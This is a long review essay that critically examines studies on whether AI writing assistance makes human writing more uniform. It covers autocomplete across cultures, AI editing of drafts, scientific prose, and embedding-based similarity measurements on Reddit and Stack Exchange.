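In a test with 16 people, drafts from a new personalised email assistant received an average quality rating of 5.81 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for a standard chat interface. People also finished later tasks 42% faster. These results show that personalisation can be useful, but they don't measure whether it keeps different people's emails distinct, since each user could be satisfied with an email that closely resembles everyone else's.

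*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) raises a further doubt, that methods for making AI output more varied may add only superficial variety, without the social background and experience behind differences in human language. This objection applies more strongly to giving each user a random tone than to learning from a person's own writing and edits, which carry at least some of that background.

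## Indian and American writers using the same autocomplete

People from different cultures bring different experiences and habits to their writing, and using the same AI assistant could reduce these differences. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with writers in India and the United States. With autocomplete, the two groups' texts became more alike, and the researchers conclude that the Indian writers moved towards American writing more than the Americans moved towards Indian writing. The evidence that the groups converged is fairly good, but it is much weaker on which group moved more.

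### The writers and the four tasks

The study included 60 Indians and 58 Americans from Prolific who had spent their whole lives in their own country. Agarwal and colleagues randomly assigned them to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. The group with AI had 36 Indians and 29 Americans, and the group without it had 24 Indians and 29 Americans. Random assignment makes the comparison between people with and without AI fair within each country, but the Indians and Americans still differed in ways other than nationality. For example, 72% of the Indians were men, compared with 48% of the Americans.

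Each participant wrote four English texts of at least 50 words. The topics followed the psychologist Geert Hofstede's "cultural onion", a model in which the visible parts of a culture surround its values. The first three texts covered symbols through favourite foods, heroes through public figures, and rituals through festivals or holidays. The fourth, an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, was meant to bring out values, such as how people treat a superior. It also gave writers little reason to name anything obviously Indian or American.

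Suggestions of up to ten words appeared in grey when the writer paused, and pressing Tab accepted them. The software gave GPT-4o the topic but not the writer's country. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. In the researchers' trials, it switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave an Indian context.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
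|---|---|---|
| Share of text from AI, Indians | | 53% |
| Share of text from AI, Americans | | 42% |
| Similarity between Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier accuracy, all four tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60% |
| Average time per task, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per task, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

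### Did the two groups become harder to tell apart?

The similarity score is the average cosine similarity between every Indian essay and every American essay on the same topic. It rose by 0.44 standard deviations when the writers used AI. But essays from the same country also became more alike, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. Some of the rise in similarity between the countries is therefore a general effect of sharing one model.

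Liu and Shu use a formula that separates the two effects, in their case for conservatives and liberals on Reddit:

$$D = h_{II} + h_{AA} - 2h_{IA}$$

Here, $h_{II}$ and $h_{AA}$ are the average similarities among Indian and among American essays, $h_{IA}$ is the average similarity between the two groups, and $D$ is the squared distance between the groups' average embeddings. If similarity scores within each country vary about as much as scores between the countries, the within-country similarities rose by about 0.03 and 0.04. $D$ then changed by 0.03 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.06, or about −0.05. So the groups moved closer together, beyond the general increase in similarity, though Agarwal and colleagues don't test this directly.

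The p-value for the rise between countries (p < 0.001) is too low, because the test treats 6,960 pairs of essays from only 118 people as independent. Text length is less likely to be a problem, because essays in all four groups were of similar length.

Agarwal and colleagues provide better evidence with a classifier, a simple statistical model they trained to predict a writer's country from an essay's embedding. When tested on essays it hadn't seen, it did worse on those written with AI, even though it had more AI-assisted essays to learn from (260, compared with 212 written without AI).

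The emails are the most convincing evidence, because each writer contributed only one. The classifier could hardly distinguish the groups in the 65 emails written with AI, since its accuracy was 60% and always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55%. The fall in accuracy of 23 percentage points is nearly three times its approximate standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it, despite the small sample.

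However, the emails may have converged on a standard business template rather than a particularly American style. Common suggestions included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which Agarwal and colleagues themselves describe as generic.

### Who moved towards whom?

To find out which group's writing accounted for the rise in similarity, Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted essays from each country with unaided essays from the other. Indian essays written with AI were 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American essays than unaided Indian essays were. American essays written with AI shifted towards unaided Indian essays by 0.12 standard deviations.

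This comparison makes sense, but both effects are small, and the researchers don't test whether they differ. The Indian writers also used more AI text. If the shift is proportional to the share of AI text, Americans who used as much as the Indians would have shifted by $0.12 \times 53/42 \approx 0.15$ standard deviations. That leaves a difference of 0.07 instead of 0.10.

Agarwal and colleagues argue against removing the difference in AI use from the analysis, because it is part of how people in the two countries respond to AI. Keeping it is reasonable for studying what happens when both groups get the same tool, but less helpful for finding out whether GPT-4o's text is itself closer to American writing. Comparing essays written by the model alone with unaided essays from each country would have tested that more directly.

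Another possible explanation is that AI corrected the Indians' grammar. The researchers checked this with LanguageTool, a program with more than 6,000 grammar rules, after turning off its spelling checker because it marked Indian names as errors. Errors fell by a similar amount in both countries, and the drop was statistically significant only for Americans (p = 0.04, against 0.18 for Indians). Grammar correction is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. But a rule checker can miss phrases that are grammatical yet sound unusual to an American, so AI could still have made the Indians' English more idiomatic.

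Without AI, the Indian essays had a lower share of distinct words than the American ones (p = 0.003), but with AI their share rose to about the American level.

### Diwali, biryani and sushi

The essays show more clearly what may have been lost. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting the house with earthen lamps. A writer who used AI called the festival a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Someone who wrote about biryani without AI described cooking it in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. A writer who used AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

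The essays in each pair are by different writers, so we don't know what the person who used AI would have written alone. The contrast is also less consistent than Agarwal and colleagues suggest. They say that the AI-assisted Diwali essays lacked details such as firecrackers, but the one they print mentions fireworks and oil lamps. In another example, a writer using AI describes offering a special dish to the gods at Ugadi, a new year festival, before the family shares it.

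There is also no good evidence that AI changed people's favourites. Three of the 36 Indians with AI chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 without it. If three of the 60 would have chosen sushi anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the AI group about 21% of the time. Almost the same share wrote about Christmas without AI (12.5%) as with it (13.9%).

Agarwal and colleagues' own list shows that 23 of 36 Indians (64%) chose an Indian public figure with AI, compared with a reported 54% without it. The paper instead reports a drop to 44%, or 16 of 36, with AI. The figure of 16 seems to be the number of different names, with Shah Rukh Khan counted once although five people chose him.

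### The effect in other languages and with other drafts

Because everyone wrote in English with the same model, the experiment can't show whether AI generally makes writing more Western. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested Japanese and American workers in their own languages. The 86 Japanese and 89 Americans in the main analysis each wrote three emails to a boss, one alone and two with complete AI drafts that they could edit.

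One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic, a style more typical of Japanese business emails. The researchers counted polite requests, apologies and similar expressions per 100 words. The table shows how each count changed from the email people wrote alone.

| AI draft | Japanese writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.70 | −0.53 |
| Indirect and apologetic | +0.23 | +4.90 |

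An AI draft can therefore make Americans write more like Japanese people, as well as the reverse. Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture, but there is a simpler explanation. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. If people send a draft almost unchanged, their style will shift most when the draft is furthest from how they normally write, even if they aren't especially susceptible to a foreign style.

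The researchers also picked drafts with the greatest contrast, so ordinary drafts would probably cause smaller shifts. Models adapt somewhat to the language of the request. Across three models, drafts requested in Japanese averaged 10.5 of these expressions per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for drafts requested in English.

The main analysis includes only people who asked for both drafts. About 97% of the Japanese participants did, but only 64% of the Americans. Some who declined wanted to use their own words, so the effect on everyone offered the tool would be smaller, particularly among Americans.

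Indians may generally rely on autocomplete more than Americans do. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) adapted the India–US experiment for 149 new participants. AI supplied 44% of the Indians' text and 18% of the Americans'. Since every participant had AI, the study can't show whether AI made Indian and American writing more similar.

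Gao and colleagues mainly tested whether a warning would help. Some participants saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to questions about values, such as how important religion or work is. Those who saw it at the start took 24% of their text from AI, compared with 36% for those who saw no chart, and their essays were less alike (0.46 against 0.53).

The other two groups, who saw the chart after answering the same questions themselves, did not write more varied essays. Their essays had average similarities of 0.58 and 0.60, higher than those of people who never saw the chart. It is too early to rely on such a chart to keep writing varied.

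### What second-language writers gain

Autocomplete saved the Indian writers as much time as the American writers. But Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the Americans benefited more, because each suggestion they accepted saved them more time. For someone who has to write an email in English, the total time saved probably matters more than the time saved per suggestion.

The researchers also report that Indians modified suggestions in significantly more tasks than Americans did (63.5% against 59.4%), which could mean that the suggestions suited Indians less. But the researchers tested this difference on 100 random resamples of the same data as if each were new evidence. Each percentage is uncertain by about four points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

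The potential gains are larger in science, where researchers often have to publish in a second language. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for statistical signs of AI writing in the abstracts of about two million preprints. After their first paper with such signs, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the archive, than similar researchers who hadn't adopted AI. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase was 24% to 46%.

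AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. Researchers have to post a paper before anyone can detect AI in it, so the apparent date of adoption is more likely to fall in a productive period. That problem affects both groups, though, and doesn't obviously explain why the increase was larger for people who probably speak English as a second language. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also finds that AI-assisted papers more often have first authors based outside English-speaking countries. This could mean AI helps these researchers publish, or only that they use it more.

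More papers don't necessarily mean fairer treatment. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they did. If editors stop treating polished English as a sign of quality, writing plainly will hurt second-language writers less. But editors may rely more on an author's reputation or university, which would hurt good researchers at little-known institutions. Second-language writers can also face false accusations, since AI detectors disproportionately flag their English as machine-written.

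Easier publication may come with some convergence on American English. In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) compared 5.65 million articles involving authors in non-English-speaking countries with American articles in the same field and year. Between 2022 and 2024, articles with words typical of AI moved 0.4% closer to the American ones than other articles did, which is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift was larger for countries whose languages are further from English, where writers probably needed the most help.

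Even this small shift may not be purely stylistic. Filimonovic and colleagues averaged the word embeddings from SciBERT, a model trained to fill in missing words in scientific text. Liu and Shu consider this type of model unsuitable for tracking similarity over time. The SciBERT analysis accounts for journal and year but not for the length of the abstracts, which can also shift the scores.

Language tools were probably making scientific English more uniform before ChatGPT. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* tested how well classifiers could guess authors' native language or variety of English from computational linguistics abstracts. With eight options, the better classifier was right 73% of the time for papers published up to 2015 and 63% for those from 2023 to 2025. Most of this drop had already appeared in papers from 2016 to 2022, when neural machine translation became widely available,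 and the later drop wasn't statistically significant. The decline was clear for Japanese and Korean authors but not for Chinese or French ones.

Some writers may be happy to lose these traces. A Japanese chemist, for example, may be glad if reviewers can't guess her native language and instead pay attention to her results. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) points out that while AI may help people meet the existing norms of English, it may also disadvantage others by making those norms seem even more like a requirement for serious science.

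The same help can feel different to people who already speak another dialect of English fluently, since a suggestion in standard English may not solve any language problem for them. In *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Black Americans described software underlining words they knew were correct, which made them feel excluded and doubt their own writing. One participant said that people assume the AI "has to be correct" because it has access to the whole internet.

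## AI editing of finished drafts

Texts should stay more varied when people write their own drafts and use AI only to revise them. In Li and colleagues' 2024 experiment, AI editing did not significantly reduce diversity. More recent work shows that AI revision often makes styles more alike, but two of the main papers appear to conflict on whether it also changes meaning.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, conclude from more than 880,000 texts that AI makes styles more uniform but largely keeps the meaning. The final version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues conclude that AI changes the meaning even when people ask for minimal edits. These conclusions conflict mostly because the two teams gave their models different instructions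 and judged meaning differently.

### Styles before and after ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues first analyzed 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts of computer science preprints. The stories and abstracts dated from 2018 to November 2024, and the news articles from 2018 to November 2023. They measured five features of each text's complexity, such as how often it repeats words and how far apart grammatically linked words are, and tracked how much these features varied between texts each month.

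In all three collections, the variance declined after ChatGPT's release. It had already been falling in the abstracts, but then fell almost three times as fast. In the news articles, it also dropped suddenly at the time of the release. That seems too early for AI to be the cause, since few local reporters can have adopted ChatGPT within weeks.

The researchers also tested whether the monthly share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written helped to predict later variance. It did for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news. The result for stories is fragile, because the model fitted 41 coefficients to 62 months of data. More than half of those months were before ChatGPT existed, so many of the detector's positives were probably false. Some of the five features change with text length, which could account for part of the trends. Because the detector works best on texts that AI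 wrote almost entirely, these trends provide little evidence about editing in particular.

### Rewriting texts from before ChatGPT

The rewriting tests are better evidence. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 of the stories and 1,000 of the abstracts, all written before ChatGPT was released, and had three models revise them. One instruction was to rephrase the text, and the other was to use the best syntax and grammar and make any other necessary revisions. The table shows how much the variance in complexity changed, calculated from the published figures.

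| Model | Abstracts, rephrase | Abstracts, grammar | Stories, rephrase | Stories, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

The paper's headline figure is a 21% to 50% reduction in variance, which leaves out the smaller falls and the one increase. Results from other collections were also mixed. Variance fell by 23% to 58% in speeches from the US Congress, but GPT-3.5 left it almost unchanged in student essays under the same two instructions. In Facebook posts, three of the twelve requests tried with GPT-3.5 raised it by 12% to 15%. AI revision therefore usually, but not always, makes complexity more uniform.

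Complexity is also a narrow measure of style. Two texts can have equally varied vocabulary and still sound very different. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, revise 300 first-person stories, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. All three changed 13 features of style in the same direction. The revised stories used fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, but longer words and a more varied vocabulary.

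The revised stories also became more alike in these features, even though the vocabulary within each story grew. When van Nuenen tried to match each revised story to its original by style alone, he succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions and hardly any of the other two models' versions.

### What a text reveals about its writer

Style carries information about the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict writers' personal traits from speeches, student essays, Facebook posts and responses to news articles, then tested them on AI-revised versions. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier misses members of a group or wrongly includes others. The last column shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over guessing disappeared after AI revision.

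| Trait | Original text | Revised text | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The paper describes this as an average drop of six points, but the classifiers were not very good to begin with, and they lost more than a third of their advantage on every trait. After revision, they also more often misclassified the writer as a Democrat, an older person, a man or someone with less empathy.

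The evidence about individual words is weaker than the paper suggests. Extraverts used slightly more pronouns, and this correlation barely changed, from 0.064 in the original texts to 0.055 after revision. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it among the patterns that AI weakened, but it only moved from just above the threshold for statistical significance to just below it. Other links shrank considerably. The difference between men and women in their use of negative emotion words fell from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations. The link between religious words and valuing purity stayed the same.

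A classifier trained on unedited text might also do badly on revised text because the clues have changed form rather than disappeared. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tested this for the tone of individual messages. They asked four small open models to polish messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity and politeness. For example, Llama 3.1 kept the prediction but removed the contempt when it changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

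Retraining the classifier on polished messages recovered only 39% of the lost information about toxicity and 54% of that about politeness. Much of the information was therefore unrecoverable, at least for this kind of classifier. We don't know whether the same is true of the personal traits in the previous table, because Sourati and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers.

The loss depended heavily on how much the model rewrote. Qwen3-14B changed 10% of the tokens and kept nearly all the information about tone. Llama 3.1 changed 36% and kept 42% of the information about toxicity. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the tokens but kept at least 89% of each signal, so rewording alone isn't the main cause of the loss. A model asked to polish a message removes insults and repeated exclamation marks, which are among the best clues to hostility.

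Whether this is a loss depends on who is reading and why. Someone who polishes an angry email probably wants the anger removed, but a moderator looking for abusive users wants to see it. In Chen and Chen's simulation, where half the senders polished their messages with AI, a toxicity ranking identified 73% of the most hostile senders who hadn't used AI and 6% of those who had.

### Edits that changed the argument

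Abdulhai and colleagues began with an experiment in which 100 native English speakers in the US wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly chose 55 who could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. They classed those who said that AI had generated less than 40% of their text as light users and the other 27 as heavy users, after checking the participants' answers against their chat logs.

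The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI (p = 0.017). This is a relative increase, so a rise from 30% to 51% would be about the same size. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. Light users' essays and ratings resembled those of people without AI, but 12 of the 28 light users had refused to let AI generate any of their essay.

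Participants chose how much to rely on AI, so people without a firm opinion may have handed over more of the writing. The heavy users also had AI write a large part of the text, so the experiment is better evidence about drafting than about editing. This is also true of the paper's comparison of human and AI-generated peer reviews for ICLR 2026. The AI reviews commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility, and gave higher scores. The difference is a full point according to the abstract, but the averages in the results are 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones on a ten-point scale.

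The evidence on editing comes from 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021. Each student revised their essay after an expert commented on it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' revisions.

The table follows one sentence from the paper's examples. The student opposed self-driving cars, and GPT-5 mini made the AI edits.

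| Version | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Student's draft | "self-driving cars will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" |
| Student's own revision | Unchanged |
| AI, "minimal" edit | "self-driving cars present serious trade-offs" |
| AI, grammar edit | Still a hindrance, but now only "likely" and "in the near term" |

Another edit reversed a student's claim. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to revise the essay for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". In the same sentence, it still said that America was not ready for self-driving cars, so the argument no longer made sense.

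All three models made the essays more formal and less personal. When asked for a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used many more adjectives. They also added words with positive and negative emotional associations. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the edits pushed essays towards support for self-driving cars, but they give examples rather than a count of how many conclusions changed. The essay in the table still opposed the cars even after its general revision, which was much more extensive than the grammar edit.

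### Moving in the same direction or moving closer together

The edited essays shifted in a common direction on the paper's maps of their embeddings, while the students' own revisions shifted less and in various directions. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the common direction as homogenisation, but texts can move the same way without getting any closer to one another. If editing adds the same vector $v$ to the embeddings $x$ and $y$ of two essays, the distance between them stays the same:

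$$\lVert (x+v)-(y+v) \rVert = \lVert x-y \rVert$$

Cosine similarity can still rise. With $x=(1,0,0)$, $y=(0,1,0)$ and $v=(0,0,1)$, it goes from 0 to 0.5 because the two essays now share a component. If that component is a formal tone, for example, the higher similarity reflects a real convergence in tone, while the essays' arguments remain as different as before.

The edited essays appear to cluster on the maps, in an area with no human essays. However, each map reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so it can hide differences in the others. The measurements by Sourati and colleagues and by van Nuenen are stronger evidence that revised texts converge, and both concern style. None of these studies shows that editing makes different people's arguments more alike.

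### Why the papers disagree about meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues used an instruction they call "minimal", which appears in their appendix as a prompt to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". A model could follow that prompt and still replace every sentence, but in the main text they describe it as a request for only the necessary corrections.

The request to revise for grammar is much closer to what most people mean by light editing, and it had far smaller effects. Without the expert's comments, the average shift in the embeddings was 0.051 for GPT-5 mini and 0.039 for Gemini, compared with 0.240 and 0.347 under the "minimal" prompt. So the finding that even minimal edits change the meaning a lot comes largely from a prompt that asked for a rewrite.

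The expert's comments also complicate the comparison, because they covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that received them with a request to fix the grammar had two conflicting tasks. Measured with a second embedding model, grammar edits shifted the text about three times as far with the comments as without them. The models may therefore have changed some of the content to follow the expert's advice.

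Prompts can't explain everything, because Sourati and colleagues also asked for free rewriting and still concluded that the meaning survived. They measured meaning by the cosine similarity between each original and its revision, which was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. This number is hard to judge because they don't say how similar two unrelated texts would be on the same scale. Four of the researchers also compared 20 Reddit stories with their revisions and rated the similarity of content at 2.97 out of 3 on average.

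This check is reassuring about stories, but a story usually has no thesis that an edit could soften. In one of the paper's examples, a narrator strapped to a chair can still twist from side to side. When asked for an academic style, GPT-3.5 wrote that "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained", which keeps the facts the same. Replacing "hindrance" with "trade-offs" in an opinion essay changes the meaning more, even though it changes less of the wording.

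Embeddings are poor at detecting changes in meaning, because a sentence and its opposite share a topic and most of their words and can easily score as very similar. van Nuenen used one of the same embedding models as Abdulhai and colleagues and found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between originals and revisions, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. He concluded that the content had survived. Abdulhai and colleagues instead compared the AI's edits with the students' own and treated a larger shift as a distortion of meaning, though a more formal style could also cause a shift.

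The two conclusions are therefore compatible. AI revision usually keeps the topic and most of the facts, but it sometimes changes how strongly the text expresses a view, or even which view it expresses. To find out how often, researchers would need people to compare the conclusions of original and edited essays without knowing which was which, and neither paper does this.

### Using AI only for polishing

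Advice to use AI "only for polishing" is sensible but limited. It leaves the ideas to the writer, but "polishing" may mean anything from fixing commas to rewriting every sentence, and the evidence suggests that the amount of rewriting matters a great deal. Someone who wants only corrections should ask for corrections rather than a better or more polished text.

*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) notes that models asked only to correct grammar routinely mix necessary corrections with changes that are a matter of taste. More precise instructions can help. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) cites evidence that the wording of the prompt alone can steer GPT models between minimal correction and freer rewriting. Software can also generate several corrections of the same text and keep only the edits that most of them share, as *Edit-level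 Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes.

Asking the model to keep the author's voice only partly prevents it from changing the style. In van Nuenen's test, this request reduced the changes in style by 32%, and the remaining changes went in the same direction as without it. The request worked fairly well at stopping the model from adding dramatic or literary phrases, but less well at stopping it from removing contractions and first-person pronouns.

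Writers also can't easily restore their voice afterwards. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) studied people who edited AI drafts to match their own style. Their edits brought back some variety, but the edited drafts still resembled each other more than they resembled the participants' unaided writing. Because these participants started with AI text, a writer who can compare a polished version with her own original should find it easier to undo unwanted changes.

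The rewriting tests probably overstate the effects of AI editing when writers are careful, because nobody reviewed the edits in those tests. A writer who sees each change separately can accept a corrected verb and reject a softened conclusion. But someone who asked only for polish has less reason to reread her own argument than someone who asked for a draft. If the AI turns "may reduce symptoms" into "reduces symptoms" and she doesn't notice, she will publish a stronger claim than she meant to, and readers will reasonably hold her responsible for it.

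## Published and online text before and after ChatGPT

If AI makes texts more alike in experiments, published writing may also have become more uniform since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the evidence so far is limited. De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis included a few studies comparing essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Dolan reports that these showed a small but significant loss of variety. Sourati and colleagues also found that the complexity of stories, news articles and abstracts became more uniform, though part of the change came too early for AI to explain.

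In an experiment, researchers randomly assign who gets AI. Outside experiments, topics, text length and the mix of writers can all change around the time AI arrives, and each of these changes can make texts look more or less alike.

### Four decades of conference papers

In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch and colleagues analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from all 44 CHI conferences between 1982 and 2026. Authors submitted papers for the 2024 conference in September 2023, so it was the first conference for which they could have used ChatGPT. The researchers compared the 2021 to 2023 conferences with those from 2024 to 2026.

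| Feature | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average word length, in letters | 5.36 | 5.63 |
| Words of seven or more letters | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 29.4 | 22.3 |
| Variety of vocabulary within a paper | 91.4 | 108.6 |
| "We", "our" and similar words, per 10,000 | 176.6 | 152.8 |
| Hedges such as "may" and "suggest", per 10,000 | 95.9 | 97.8 |
| Variation in sentence length | 0.54 | 0.54 |

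The changes in the first five rows are larger than any earlier change between neighbouring three-year periods. The papers became denser and harder to read, but their authors hedged about as often as before and varied their sentence length just as much.

Kosch and colleagues conclude that CHI prose did not become homogenised, but nearly all of these measures describe individual papers rather than differences between papers. Their most direct measure of similarity between papers is the share of distinct four-word phrases that appear in at least two papers. They calculated it for each year by repeatedly drawing 25 papers and keeping the first 2,000 words of each. The share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. Even the peak amounts to only about 225 shared phrases in 25 papers, compared with about 195 in 2009–2020.

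The rise in shared phrases also began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Kosch and colleagues make the same argument about word length. They fitted two straight lines to the yearly figures, one before and one after a break, and estimated that the best-fitting break was 2021 for the share of long words and 2022 for average word length. They conclude that AI sped up a trend that had already started.

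That interpretation fits the fall in reading ease reasonably well, which dropped by 4.0 points between 2020 and 2023 and by another 9.7 by 2026. It fits vocabulary less well, because the variety score was 93.6 in 2020, 91.8 in 2023 and 128.9 in 2026, so the growth came after ChatGPT. A two-line model can place a break too early when a change starts slowly and then accelerates. However, several measures jumped only in 2026, and Kosch and colleagues treat that year's figures as provisional because a change in how the publisher produced the files could have affected them.

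### More papers, and more similar ones

A much larger study suggests the opposite. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about a feature in the journal *Nature*, describes an analysis of more than 400,000 papers in Web of Science, a database of scientific journals. After ChatGPT's release, authors published more papers on average, and the papers became more similar in content and style.

The article doesn't report the size of the increase or how the researchers measured similarity. With 400,000 papers, even a tiny change will be statistically significant, so the number of papers is little reason to trust the finding. It matters more whether the measure responds to anything other than similarity.

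### A convergence on Reddit that came mostly from comment length

Liu and Shu show how badly this can go wrong by re-examining an earlier study by Liu of 6.06 million comments from 2019 to 2025 on two Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. In the original analysis, comments by conservatives had been growing less alike, but after December 2022 their similarity was 0.0081 higher than expected from the earlier trend. The similarity of liberals' comments on their own forum shifted far less. These results seemed to show that AI had made conservatives in particular write more alike.

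But the conservatives' comments had also become shorter, falling from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then staying at about that length. The original study represented each comment by the average of its token vectors from DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare texts. Averages over many tokens tend to differ less than averages over a few, just as two large samples from a population usually have closer averages than two small ones.

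A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose every token's vector is the sum of a part $m$ that all tokens share and a random part with variance $\sigma^2$. Two unrelated comments of $k$ tokens then have a cosine similarity of about

$$\cos \approx \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/k}$$

If $\sigma^2$ equals $\lVert m \rVert^2$, the similarity is 0.91 for comments of ten tokens and 0.99 for comments of 150 tokens, although the comments have nothing in common beyond the shared part.

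To measure the effect of length in real text, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10 words and, separately, to its first 150. The average similarity under DeBERTa was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones. That difference of 0.064 is eight times the reported break, even though both versions came from the same comments.

Choosing a better model helps only sometimes. BGE, a model trained to compare texts, gave 0.452 for the short versions and 0.612 for the long ones. Another such model, mpnet, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

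Shrinking comments should lower similarity under DeBERTa, but they produced an apparent rise because the analysis compares later similarity with a projection of the earlier trend. Suppose shorter comments reduce similarity from 0.950 in 2019 to 0.944 in 2022, or 0.002 a year. A straight line then predicts 0.940 for 2024. If comments stop shrinking after 2022, similarity stays at 0.944, and the 0.004 difference appears as an increase even though similarity has not risen since 2022.

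### Replacing every comment with a random one

Liu and Shu then ran a placebo test in which they replaced each comment in their sample with a random comment of roughly equal length from any group and any month. The replacements had the same pattern of lengths over time, but their topics, authors and dates were unrelated to the original group. Any apparent effect of AI in this scrambled data must come from length or chance.

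In the real sample, the change among conservatives was 0.0089 larger than the change among liberals. In the scrambled data, which served as a placebo, the gap averaged 0.0072, or 81% of the original. The scrambled data also reproduced most of the change among conservatives, 0.0051 out of 0.0062. Liu and Shu repeated the scrambling 50 times, and 58% of the runs gave a statistically significant result.

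Among comments of similar length, the gap between the camps was no longer significant under any of the three models. With mpnet and all 6.06 million comments, the estimated gap was 0.00 standard deviations.

This is strong evidence against a special effect on conservatives, but the evidence against a general convergence is weaker. When Liu and Shu estimated the earlier trend from 2021 and 2022 only, all four groups (both camps on both forums) later ended up 2.1 to 3.2 standard deviations above it, even after accounting for length. Two years of data are too few to predict the next three with much confidence, so this isn't good evidence that AI made everyone more alike either. The statistical test also gives too many false positives. On artificial data with no change in length and no break, it found a significant result in 10% to 15% of runs instead of the expected 5%.

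### Longer answers on Stack Exchange

Length can also mislead in the other direction. Liu and Shu analysed 575,000 answers posted between January 2018 and March 2024 on eight sites in Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network. Four sites were technical, and the others covered history, philosophy, English and travel.

On two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, similarity under DeBERTa jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. Many people now take technical questions to a chatbot, so a report that AI had homogenised these sites would have sounded plausible. But the answers had also become longer, and the placebo jumped by even more than the real data:

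| Site | Average words before | Average words after | Jump in similarity | Jump in placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super User | 103 | 109 | 1.62 | 1.90 |
| Unix & Linux | 95 | 110 | 1.63 | 2.09 |

Six extra words per answer can matter this much because the jumps are measured in units of the usual monthly variation, which is very small when each month's figure is an average of up to 2,000 answers. After accounting for length, Liu and Shu found no evidence with any model that the technical sites had become more homogeneous.

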